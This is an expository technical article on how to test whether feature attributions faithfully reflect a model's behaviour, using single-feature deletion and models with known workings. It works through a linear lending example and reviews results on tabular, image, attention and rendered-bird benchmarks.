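# Testing the faithfulness of feature attributions by deleting single features and by using models with known workings

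## What does it mean for a feature attribution to be faithful, and how can that be tested?

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each feature, or piece of the input, a score for how much it contributed to that output. Attribution methods are among the main tools of explainable AI, the field that tries to make opaque models understandable to people. A doctor might use an attribution to check whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer might use one to find the misleading feature behind an error.

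Faithfulness matters legally in lending. A US creditor who rejects a loan application must send the applicant a notice listing the "principal reasons". If a machine-learning model made the decision, an attribution is one way to find those reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, point out that both the regulation and the purposes of the underlying law require the stated reasons to reflect the actual basis of the decision.

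Suppose a lender's model $f$ takes three features: income, years in the current job and outstanding debt. It turns an applicant's list of numbers $x = (x_1, x_2, x_3)$ into a score $f(x)$, and higher scores favour approval. An attribution for this applicant is a second list, $\phi = (\phi_1, \phi_2, \phi_3)$. A positive $\phi_1$ means the applicant's income raised the score, and a negative $\phi_3$ means debt lowered it. The features would be words in a text classifier, and pixels or patches of pixels in an image classifier.

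### How explainers arrive at their scores

An explainer is a method that produces attributions. Most explainers need a replacement value, or baseline, to stand in for a feature they treat as absent, because a feature contributes to an output only relative to what the output would otherwise have been. Common choices are zero, the population average and a value drawn from the training data. For images, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also lists a blurred copy of the picture.

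Five explainers recur in the literature:

- Occlusion swaps one feature, or one patch of an image, for its replacement value and takes the resulting drop in output as the score.
- Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature, that is, by how fast the output would change if the feature moved slightly.
- Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the distance the feature travelled. This helps when an effect has levelled off. For $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, with baseline 0, Sarpong and Commey's example gives a score of about 0.993, which is the whole change in output, while gradient times input gives about 0.034.
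- LIME makes many altered copies of the input with some features switched off, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs of $f$ on those copies. The coefficients of the linear model are the scores.
- SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, estimates the Shapley value of each feature.

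The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the features are the players. Start with every feature absent, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ comes in. That change can depend on which features were already there, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

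$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, minus its output when all are absent. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. An exact calculation needs $v$ for all $2^d$ sets, which Sarpong and Commey say is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so SHAP usually approximates the sum. Occlusion uses only one term of the sum, the one in which every other feature is present.

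Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given definition of an absent feature, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes the same or more in every context. The proof is a good reason to prefer Shapley values if one wants those properties, but it doesn't determine which value should replace an absent feature or guarantee that an approximation is close to the exact value for a particular model.

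The explainers also disagree in practice. Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order. A lender could therefore send the same applicant different reasons depending on which software it used.

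### Faithfulness and plausibility

People usually judge an explanation by whether it makes sense to them. This conflates two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process.

Suppose a classifier labels the review "The sequel is superb" as positive based only on the word "sequel", because it learned from lopsided training data that reviews containing that word tend to be positive. A faithful attribution gives "sequel" the highest score, which looks wrong because most readers would expect that score to go to "superb". An attribution that favors "superb" is plausible but false. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, since faithfulness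 can carry legal consequences. In the loan example, the applicant would get a sensible-sounding reason that had nothing to do with the refusal.

You can't tell whether an attribution is faithful just by looking at it. If it looks odd, either the model reasons badly or the explainer has failed, and the attribution doesn't show which. One that looks sensible can also mislead. Adebayo and colleagues found that some heatmaps for image classifiers closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines and has no knowledge of the classifier. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird lit up may well conclude that the classifier looked at the bird, even though an edge detector would highlight much the same outline.

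The definition of faithfulness has a looseness of its own. Jacovi and Goldberg speak of the model's reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues speak of its behaviour for a particular input. Two models can give identical outputs and reach them by different internal routes, so an attribution could match the behaviour of both and the reasoning of only one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) has a more exact version, built on behaviour. It counts an attribution as faithful relative to a stated family of interventions and a stated tolerance, under two conditions:

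1. Agreement: the scores predict the effects of those interventions on the output, within the tolerance.
2. Validity: the interventions produce inputs of a kind that training prepared the model to handle.

The second condition is needed because a model's output on a damaged input may reveal little about how the model processes normal inputs.

Faithfulness has more than one exact definition. Shanklin and colleagues compare three established criteria. Infidelity measures how far the change in output predicted by the scores is from the actual change when the input is perturbed. Sufficiency measures how much of the output is lost when only the top-scoring features are kept, and comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when those features are removed. For any two of the three criteria, Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which one explanation scores better on the first criterion and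 another scores better on the second. They conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that leaves several choices open, such as which changes to make to the input and how to combine the results. On that view, a test result means little unless one knows which choices the tester made.

### Testing without an answer key

Researchers can check a loan model's predictions by counting later defaults, but they have no comparable record for attributions. The training data contain only the correct outputs, not the correct attribution scores. An engineer can read every parameter of a trained network, but reading millions of parameters does not reveal how much each feature counted, such as 3 for income and −1 for debt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, concludes that researchers therefore have to assess faithfulness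 through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

Using people's judgments of which features ought to matter as the answer key measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. People may be right about loans or film reviews but wrong about what the model does, so a faithful explanation of a badly trained model would get a low score.

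Two tests of faithfulness avoid human judgement about which features ought to matter. The single-deletion test replaces one feature at a time in the input to the model of interest, records the change in output (the deletion effect), and compares these effects with the attribution scores. If the attribution is faithful in this sense, the features with the highest scores produce the largest changes, and a feature with a score of zero produces none. The white-box check uses a different model whose decision process the tester already knows. The tester runs the explainer on this model as if it were a black box and compares the result with a reference attribution, the scores that the known process implies.

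Both names come from *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed papers from twelve major computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. It divides explanation quality into twelve properties and places both tests under "correctness", its term for faithfulness. Plausibility falls under a separate property, "coherence". Of the 361 papers included, 312 introduced a new explanation method, often a feature attribution method. Of those 312, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable. About 58% included a quantitative evaluation and 22% a study with human users, and a paper could do both.

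However, many quantitative evaluations measured plausibility rather than faithfulness. The review's catalogue cites about 60 papers that compared explanations with expectations from domain knowledge, which is a measure of plausibility. It cites 7 papers for the white-box check, 10 for single deletion, and 31 for incremental deletion, which removes features cumulatively in order of their scores and tracks the output as they are removed.

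*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger review, found the same imbalance. It covers 362 publications that proposed a metric or a variant of one, and sorts the metrics into 41 groups. Single deletion falls under unguided perturbation fidelity, because the explainer's scores don't determine which features to change. Incremental deletion uses the scores to choose the features, so it falls under guided perturbation fidelity.

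| Test | Papers cited by Nauta and colleagues | Group in Dembinsky and colleagues | Papers cited for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single deletion | 10 | Unguided perturbation fidelity | 10 |
| White-box check | 7 | White box model check | 12 |
| Incremental deletion | 31 | Guided perturbation fidelity | 75 |

Nauta and colleagues counted papers that used a test, while Dembinsky and colleagues counted papers that proposed one, and the later groups are broader than the individual tests they contain. The two columns of counts therefore do not form a time series. Within each column, incremental deletion still has by far the highest count.

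Dembinsky and colleagues also rank the groups on five levels, according to how much each metric interferes with the model or the data. Unguided perturbation is on the third level because it changes the input but not the model. The white-box check is on the fifth because it needs a specially chosen model. Metrics on the first three levels evaluate an explanation of the model in use, while those on the last two evaluate the explainer in general, under altered or purpose-built conditions. The lender can therefore run a single-deletion test on the application it refused, but a white-box check would show only how the explainer performed on some other model. That model might be a linear model, a decision tree or a small hand-set network. DFKI, the German research centre behind the review, lists all three in its online version.

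### An example on which both tests agree

A linear model is simple enough for both tests at once. Let the lender's model be

$$f(x) = 3x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3,$$

with income, years in the job and debt each on a scale where 0 is the average applicant. The applicant is $x = (1, 1, 1)$, one step above average on all three, and the replacement value is 0. The model's output is $3 + 2 - 1 = 4$.

For the single-deletion test, replace each feature in turn and leave the other two in place:

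- Without income, $f(0,1,1) = 1$, so the deletion effect is $4 - 1 = 3$.
- Without years in the job, $f(1,0,1) = 2$, so the effect is $4 - 2 = 2$.
- Without debt, $f(1,1,0) = 5$, so the effect is $4 - 5 = -1$.

The deletion effects are $(3, 2, -1)$. The white-box check requires no deletions because the formula is known. Each feature contributes its weight times the difference between its value and the replacement value, which again gives $(3, 2, -1)$. Lundberg and Lee state the same rule for SHAP on linear models with independent features, with each feature's average as the replacement value. Occlusion, gradient times input and integrated gradients also return $(3, 2, -1)$, as does LIME without its penalty for complicated explanations.

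Suppose a faulty explainer returns $(2, 3, -1)$. Both tests reveal the error. Deleting income changes the output more than deleting years in the job, but the scores rank them the other way round. The weights in the formula also contradict the scores. A loan officer might still find the explanation reasonable, since a steady job sounds like a good reason to lend, and the scores add up to 4, as they should.

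The tests agree here because the model is a sum of separate terms. Deleting income removes only the term $3x_1$, so the effect is 3 whatever the applicant's debts are, and the order in which features are added makes no difference to the Shapley value. The tests must also use the same replacement value to agree. With 0.5 in place of 0, the deletion effects would be $(1.5, 1, -0.5)$, and a tester who kept $(3, 2, -1)$ as the reference attribution would find a mismatch in size caused entirely by the choice of replacement value.

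## How is a single-deletion test run, and what do its scores measure?

In the lending example, the tester replaced three features one at a time and compared the deletion effects with the attribution scores. A test on a trained model works the same way, but the tester must first make a few choices, some of which can change the result.

### The procedure

1. Choose the output. For a classifier this is usually either the probability of one class or its logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The class must stay the same throughout. Shanklin and colleagues fix it as the class the model predicts for the full input, even if a deletion makes the model prefer another one.
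2. Choose the features. These might be columns of a table, words, patches of an image, or parts of an object.
3. Choose a replacement value $b_i$ for each feature.
4. Run the model on the full input. Then, for each feature in turn, replace that feature alone, run the model again and record the deletion effect
$$\Delta_i = f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = b_i]}).$$
Restore the feature before moving on to the next one.
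5. Run the explainer on the same input and output, and compare its scores $\phi_i$ with the effects $\Delta_i$.
6. Repeat for many inputs and average the results.

The choice of class in step 1 matters most when the model is wrong. If a scan shows a tumour and the model predicts "healthy", a patch that supports "healthy" will usually count against "tumour", so its deletion effect changes sign with the class. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, notes that perturbation tests are sensitive to this choice, to the size of the deleted regions and to the replacement. Testers make these choices differently. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found little consistency in how published work calculated such metrics for image explanations, and showed that the inconsistencies could significantly affect the measured fidelity.

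The comparison in step 5 can go wrong if the scores and the deletion effects are in different units. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, correctly show that an extra dollar grows faster in the second investment. But suppose the person put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second. With zero as the replacement value, the deletion effects are \$105,000 and \$10,000, the opposite order. A tester who compared the raw slopes with these effects would fail an explanation that gives the slopes correctly. To avoid this, the tester multiplies each slope by the difference between the feature's value and its replacement value before comparing.

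A single-deletion test on an input with $d$ features takes $d + 1$ model calls, one for the full input and one for each deletion. Testing $N$ inputs takes $N(d+1)$ calls, plus whatever the explainer needs. The loan example takes four calls. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels would take 50,177 if the tester deleted every pixel separately, so testers usually delete patches or test only a sample of pixels. *DECAF* (You, 2026) counts the calls that several explainers need for one picture from ImageNet-9, a set of natural images. Occlusion took 49 forward passes, gradient times input took one forward and one backward pass, and integrated gradients took 16 of each.

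The averaging in step 6 can hide failures. A mean correlation of 0.8 over 100 applicants could come from a correlation of 0.8 for every applicant, or from 1 for 90 of them and −1 for the other 10. A lender that must give each applicant an accurate reason would want to know which, so the spread is worth reporting along with the mean.

### Correlation scores

The most common way to compare the two lists is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

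$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\phi_i - \bar\phi)(\Delta_i - \bar\Delta)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\phi_i - \bar\phi)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\Delta_i - \bar\Delta)^2}}$$

The bars denote averages over the features of one input. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the effects increase linearly with the scores.

In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) removed features, measured the drop in the probability of the predicted class, and correlated the drops with the explainer's scores. They don't specify the type of correlation, but the word ordinarily means Pearson's.

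Two more general measures reduce to nearly the same thing when the tester deletes one feature at a time. Ancona and colleagues say an attribution has sensitivity-$n$ if, for every set of $n$ features, the scores in the set add up to the change in output when all $n$ are set to zero. At $n = 1$, this means $\phi_i = \Delta_i$ for every feature. Since explainers rarely meet this condition exactly, Ancona and colleagues measure how close they come. They draw 100 random sets per input, compute Pearson's correlation between the summed scores and the output changes, and average over about a thousand inputs. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) introduced faithfulness correlation in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*. It also correlates summed scores with output changes over sets of a fixed size, but it allows replacement values other than zero. With sets of size one, it is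 the correlation between $\phi_i$ and $\Delta_i$.

Bhatt and colleagues caution that sampling feature sets may give an inaccurate estimate. When each set holds one feature, there are only $d$ sets, so a tester whose data has few features can avoid the problem by testing them all. Sampling can still miss most of an image, since a handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels and 100 single-pixel draws test at most 13% of them.

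The correlation is a weaker requirement than the property it stands in for. Take the deletion effects from the lending example, $(3, 2, -1)$, and suppose an explainer returns $(3, 2, 1)$. It has the sign of debt wrong: the applicant's above-average debt lowered the score by 1, and the explainer credits it with raising the score by 1. The deviations from the mean are $(1, 0, -1)$ for the attribution and $(\tfrac53, \tfrac23, -\tfrac73)$ for the effects, so

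$$r = \frac{\tfrac53 + 0 + \tfrac73}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\tfrac{78}{9}}} \approx 0.96.$$

The correlation is high even though debt's score has the wrong sign, because the formula subtracts the mean from each list. This preserves the fact that debt has the lowest score, but not that the score should be negative. For example, adding 2 to every correct score gives $(5, 4, 1)$, which has the same wrong sign and a correlation of exactly 1.

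Rank correlation discards even more information. Spearman's version replaces the numbers in each list with their ranks and then applies Pearson's formula. Since $(3, 2, 1)$ and $(3, 2, -1)$ put the features in the same order, their rank correlation is 1.

*FunnyBirds* (2023), a dataset of computer-generated bird pictures for testing explainers, uses rank correlation for its single-deletion score. The birds have five removable parts: beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The tester adds up the attribution over the pixels of each part, removes the parts one at a time, and computes the rank correlation $\rho_n$ between the totals and the drops in the logit for picture $n$. The final score is

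$$SD = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n,$$

which moves the average from the range −1 to 1 into the range 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 therefore means no correlation on average, although a reader might take it for half marks. The measure is still in use: *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the same score, along with a small widening of each part's outline so that its edges count too.

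Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients can differ widely when one feature dominates. Suppose the deletion effects are $(100, 3, 2, 1)$ and the attribution is $(100, 1, 2, 3)$. Pearson's correlation is above 0.999 because the first feature accounts for nearly all the variation. Spearman's rank correlation is only 0.2 because the other three features are in reverse order. Pearson's is more useful for testing whether an attribution finds the main reason for a decision, but here it greatly overstates how well the attribution orders all the features.

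Some testers deliberately ignore the signs of attribution scores. In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) propose a monotonicity score, which is the rank correlation between the absolute values of the attribution scores and the expected loss in prediction quality when each feature's value is unknown. This is reasonable for finding which features a model relies on. But it can't distinguish $(3, 2, 1)$ from $(3, 2, -1)$, so it would be a poor choice for a lender who has to say what counted against an applicant.

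### Checking zeros and sizes

A feature that has no effect on the output should get an attribution score of zero. Nauta and colleagues say a single-deletion test makes it possible to check this, and call it the "null attribute" check. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez measure it with what they call non-sensitivity, which is the number of features that have a zero score although the model depends on them, or a nonzero score although it doesn't. A perfect result is 0. To decide whether the model depends on a feature, they average over its possible values, since one replacement value might leave the output unchanged by coincidence.

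The count includes cases where an explainer gives credit to an unused feature and cases where it denies credit to one that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) has a formal rule against denying credit, called Sensitivity(a). If an input and a baseline differ in one feature and the model's predictions for them differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. Plain gradients break the rule when the output has levelled off, because the slope at the input is then zero.

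The zero-effect check does not test the scores of features whose deletion changes the output. All three deletion effects in the lending example are non-zero, so $(3, 2, 1)$ passes, and so does $(-50, 0.1, 7)$. Exact zeros are also rare in practice, because an explainer that works by sampling may give an unused feature a score of 0.0001, so the tester needs a tolerance. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* describes the bird-picture protocol as selecting the parts whose individual removal changes the logit by less than 5%.

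Infidelity does take account of sizes and signs. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{\top}\Phi - \bigl(f(x) - f(x - I)\bigr)\right)^2\right].$$

$I$ is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input, and $\Phi$ is an attribution in the form of slopes, so $I^{\top}\Phi$ is the change in output that the attribution predicts. The measure is the average squared error of that prediction. Now let each change replace a single feature, chosen with equal probability. Write $\phi_i$ for the slope times the distance $x_i - b_i$, and the formula becomes

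$$\mathrm{INFD} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\phi_i - \Delta_i)^2.$$

For the wrong-sign attribution $(3, 2, 1)$ this is $(0 + 0 + 4)/3 \approx 1.33$, while the correct attribution scores 0. Here is how several attributions fare against the deletion effects $(3, 2, -1)$:

| Attribution | Pearson | Rank correlation | Infidelity | Correct signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
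| (3, 2, 1) | 0.96 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 of 3 |
| (5, 4, 1) | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 of 3 |
| (2, 3, −1) | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 3 of 3 |
| (30, 20, −10) | 1 | 1 | 378 | 3 of 3 |

The scores rank mistakes differently. Both correlations give a better score to $(3, 2, 1)$, which has the wrong sign for debt, than to $(2, 3, -1)$, which swaps income and years in the job. Infidelity gives the better score to $(2, 3, -1)$. An explainer could therefore come first or second in a comparison depending on which score is used, even with the same model, deletions and attributions.

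The last row shows a drawback of infidelity, which gives by far the worst score to an attribution that is ten times too large but right in every proportion. Correlation is a sensible choice for the many explainers that return scores on an arbitrary scale, such as a heatmap stretched to run from 0 to 1. Infidelity is also in squared units of the model's output, so a value of 1.33 is hard to interpret without knowing how large the effects are. When an explainer is meant to predict actual changes in output, I expect a careful report to give both kinds of score and the share of correct signs, which requires no extra model calls.

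### Logits and probabilities

The choice between logits and probabilities changes the deletion effects themselves. Suppose the lender's score of 4 is a logit, the logarithm of the odds that the applicant will repay. The model turns a logit $s$ into a probability with the function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, which gives 0.982 for this applicant. The deletions work out as follows:

| Deleted feature | Logit afterwards | Effect on logit | Probability afterwards | Effect on probability |
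|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 3 | 0.731 | 0.251 |
| Years in the job | 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.101 |
| Debt | 5 | −1 | 0.993 | −0.011 |

Both columns of effects have the same order and signs because $\sigma$ always rises with $s$, so the deletion that lowers the logit most also lowers the probability most. But the relative sizes of the effects differ. Income has 1.5 times the effect of years in the job on the logit, but about 2.5 times the effect on the probability. Debt's effect is a third the size of income's on the logit, but less than a twentieth on the probability.

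If the logit is additive, deleting income lowers it by 3, whatever its starting value. The drop in probability does depend on the starting logit, because $\sigma$ is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Lowering the logit from 1.5 to −1.5 reduces the probability by 0.64, while lowering it from 10 to 7 reduces the probability by less than 0.001.

This can mislead a tester who explains one output and tests against the other. The correct logit attribution, $(3, 2, -1)$, has a Pearson correlation of 1 with the effects on the logit but only 0.93 with the effects on the probability. The attribution $(3, 2, 1)$, which has the wrong sign for debt, gets 0.997 on the probability. It scores higher because the effect of debt on the probability is so close to zero that its sign hardly changes the correlation. Rank correlation doesn't favor the faulty attribution here, since it gives both a 1, but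 it also doesn't detect the wrong sign.

With more than two classes, features can rank differently depending on whether the test measures the change in the target class's logit or in its probability. The probability also depends on the other classes' logits, which a deletion can change. Suppose the target class has a logit of 4 and its only serious competitor has a logit of 3, so the target's probability is about 0.73. If deleting a feature lowers the target's logit to 3 and the competitor's to 0, the target's probability rises to about 0.95 even though its logit fell. The feature supported the target class but supported the competitor more. Both measurements are correct, so the tester has to decide whether the attribution was meant to explain the logit or the probability.

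### Why occlusion always passes

When occlusion uses the same features, output and replacement values as the test, its scores are the deletion effects, so a perfect result shows only that the tester ran the same calculation twice. Both correlations are then 1 whenever they are defined, infidelity is 0, and every sign is right. Ancona and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion satisfies sensitivity-1 "by construction".

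Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the tester's choice of changes in the infidelity formula determines in advance which attribution has the lowest infidelity. If the changes set one feature at a time to zero, that attribution is occlusion. If they shift one feature by a vanishingly small amount, it is the gradient. If they remove random groups of features with a particular set of probabilities, it is the Shapley value.

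The circularity can also be partial. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola built a network whose output is a sum of terms, each a coefficient multiplied by a feature, and whose explanation consists of the coefficients. To delete a feature, they set its coefficient to zero. They argue that this is more reliable than blacking out pixels, and it avoids feeding the network a damaged picture. But it removes exactly the term that the coefficient describes, which gives the network's own explanation an advantage over one from an outside explainer such as LIME.

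You's explainer raises a similar issue. It gradually reveals an input and an altered copy, and uses the final difference between the model's outputs for the two to interpret the earlier differences. If the altered copy lacks one feature, the final difference is that feature's deletion effect. A test that makes the same deletion would then compare the explainer's scores with a number used to produce them.

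Anyone who wants deletion effects can compute them directly, but the test is still informative about explainers that work differently. Gradient times input needs two passes through the network, while occlusion may need dozens or thousands. If gradient times input gives scores that match the deletion effects on a sample of inputs, a developer can use it on the rest and avoid most of the computation. Ancona and colleagues found some networks on which its scores came close to the deletion effects. The test can also show whether a Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over many contexts, predicts what happens when that feature alone changes for this applicant. The definition of a Shapley value doesn't guarantee this for a model with interactions.

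A low test score shows that the attribution is a poor guide to the effects of single deletions with the chosen replacement values. The explainer may still have calculated correctly, because a correct Shapley value can differ from a deletion effect. Whether that difference is a fault depends on what the user takes the attribution to mean. The test is right for an applicant who reads "debt: −1" as "with average debt, my score would have been 1 higher", because that is a claim about a single deletion.

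### Small numbers, ties and random attributions

Correlations over a handful of features are very noisy. With two features, Pearson's correlation is always 1, −1 or undefined. Three features have six possible orders, and three of these have a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the true order, so an explainer that ranked the loan features at random would reach 0.5 or better half the time. With the five parts of a bird, a random order would reach 0.9 or better one time in 24.

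Averaging scores over many inputs makes it easier to rule out chance. For random orders of $d$ features without ties, the rank correlation has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d-1}$, which is 0.5 for five parts, so a score of 0.3 on a single picture could easily be chance. Over 100 pictures with independent random orders, the standard deviation of the mean falls to 0.05, and a mean of 0.3 would be hard to attribute to chance.

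The correlation between deletion effects and attributions is undefined when either list is constant. Let $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, with every feature at 1 and a replacement value of 0. The deletion effects are $(1, 1, 1)$, and a perfect explainer returns the same values. Neither list varies, so Pearson's formula divides zero by zero. Shanklin and colleagues therefore require both lists to have positive variance. Rank correlation is also undefined here, but infidelity is correctly 0. A tester who drops such inputs should report how many, because the average no longer covers every input.

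Near-ties are harder to notice. If the effects are 1.00, 1.01 and 0.99, the correlation can still be computed, but it depends on differences that may be too small to matter. A very confident classifier can produce near-ties when the output is a probability, since every deletion may leave the probability close to 1.

A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Nauta and colleagues recommend comparing incremental deletion results with those of a random ranking, and DFKI's catalogue lists random feature selections and edge detectors among the baselines for such tests. For single deletion, the tester can similarly shuffle each attribution's values among the features many times, compute the score each time, and see how often the shuffled attributions score as well as the explainer's.

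A random attribution is easy to beat, however. If income is the most important feature for nearly every applicant, an explainer that always returned the same ranking with income at the top would score well without using any information about the applicant. A second comparison, against one fixed ranking for all inputs, would reveal this. For infidelity, the useful comparison is an all-zero attribution. In a 1,000-word document where one word has an effect of 1 and the others have none, the all-zero attribution has an infidelity of only 0.001, even though it misses the one word that mattered.

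## What have single-deletion tests found?

Results of single-deletion tests range from no measurable agreement between attribution scores and deletion effects to rank correlations of about 0.7. In early tests, researchers deleted parts of the input, such as table columns, words or parts of a picture. More recently, they have often deleted a feature inside the model, or a whole passage from a language model's prompt.

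### Tables and pixels

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran their 2018 test on classification datasets from the public UCI repository. They compared LIME and SHAP, each with 100 samples per explanation, with the coefficients of their self-explaining network. They plotted the correlations but gave no numbers in the text, and concluded that existing explainers fall short of their requirements that explanations be understandable, faithful and stable.

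This is weak evidence against the faithfulness of LIME and SHAP. Deleting a feature by zeroing its coefficient favours the network's own explanation, and the LIME and SHAP estimates may have been noisy with 100 samples.

Kavak and Wachinger (2026) still use a version of the score to test attributions for image classifiers in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*. They sort the 150,528 colour values of a picture by attribution and divide them into 48 equal groups. They then replace the values in a group with the average colour of the training images, and correlate the changes in the prediction with the groups' total attributions.

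Across three datasets and two classifiers, integrated gradients with the usual black baseline had an average correlation of 0.16, and gradient times input averaged 0.25. Integrated gradients rose to 0.37 with a baseline of random noise. Averaging over 16 such baselines raised it to 0.55, the best result of all 15 explainers. It is therefore hard to learn much about integrated gradients in general from a test without knowing which settings were used.

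The scores are also less comparable between explainers than they appear, because each explainer's own ranking determines which values go into which group, and therefore which deletions it is tested on. Plain gradients score 0.19 both with and without their signs, which suggests that the score does not reflect whether a feature counted for or against the class.

### Attention weights

Many text classifiers of the late 2010s used attention, which gives each word a weight. The weights add up to 1, and a word with a larger weight contributes more to the prediction. The weights look like a ready-made attribution, and researchers often displayed them as one.

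In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with leave-one-out effects, another name for deletion effects. Their classifier was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions. They removed each word in turn, ran the classifier again, and measured the change in its predicted probabilities by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes across all classes. They then compared the weights with the effects using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of word pairs that both rank in the same order, minus the share that they rank in opposite orders.

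*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that Jain and Wallace found no consistent correlation between attention weights and the effects of deleting single features. The weights did not consistently match gradients either. When Jain and Wallace shuffled the weights, or searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, they found many alternatives that gave similar predictions.

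Whether attention reflects a model's reasoning seems to depend on the task. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) describes a manual check of 100 examples with original attention weights and 100 with shuffled weights for each of two kinds of task. When the model classified a single text, its prediction usually stayed correct even with shuffled weights. The paper concludes that attention does reflect the model's reasoning when the task is to compare two texts.

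Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero instead of deleting words. The two methods differ in a recurrent network because its internal representation of each word also carries information about the words around it. In "the acting was awful", the representation of "was" may contain much of the meaning of "awful". Deleting "awful" changes both representations, while zeroing its attention weight leaves the representation of "was" unchanged.

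Zeroing the highest attention weight often had a larger effect than zeroing a lower one, but in many cases it had little effect. Serrano and Smith examined those cases by zeroing several weights together, which is closer to incremental deletion, and found that the representations with the highest weights were often not the set that mattered most to the decision. The weights were a better guide when the network had not mixed information between words before weighting them. This supports the idea that part of the problem is treating the weight at a word's position as a weight on that word alone.

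These experiments are good evidence against treating raw attention weights as an importance ranking in the recurrent classifiers of the time. They don't rule out explainers that use attention in other ways. In the bird-picture experiments described next, a method designed for transformers, which are networks built around attention, got the second-best overall explanation score.

### Whole parts of rendered birds

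When a classifier's output changes after a grey square is placed over part of a picture, the tester can't tell whether the change came from hiding the feature or from adding the square. In *FunnyBirds* (2023), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth avoid this problem by rendering the picture again without one part of the bird, such as its beak.

They also trained the classifiers on such pictures. The 50,000 training images include birds with parts missing, so a test image of a bird without a beak resembles images the model was trained on. Each of the 50 species has a unique combination of the five removable parts. When a training image shows an incomplete bird, every species that has all of the remaining parts counts as a correct answer.

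The test covered 24 combinations of explainer and network on 500 pictures. Every method was weak on correctness, which the framework measures only by single deletion. The explainers tended to find the important areas but did not reliably show how important each one was. LIME, for example, was about as good as integrated gradients at covering the relevant parts but could not give meaningful importance scores.

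The classifiers were trained on images of birds with missing parts, so strange inputs probably didn't cause the low scores. Hesse and colleagues leave open whether the explainers are wrong or one number per part is too simple a description of the network. The test can't be used to distinguish these explanations because it assumes that the network processes each part separately, and real networks may not.

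The ranking of explainers changed with the network. The overall score averages three properties: correctness, whether the explanation covers all the relevant parts, and whether it changes with the class it explains. On the ResNet-50 network, gradient times input scored 0.64 and RISE, which covers random regions of the picture and records the outputs, scored 0.62. On VGG16, gradient times input scored 0.69 and RISE scored 0.78. The pictures and removable parts were the same for both networks, so a developer who picked an explainer from the ResNet-50 results could have made the wrong choice for VGG16.

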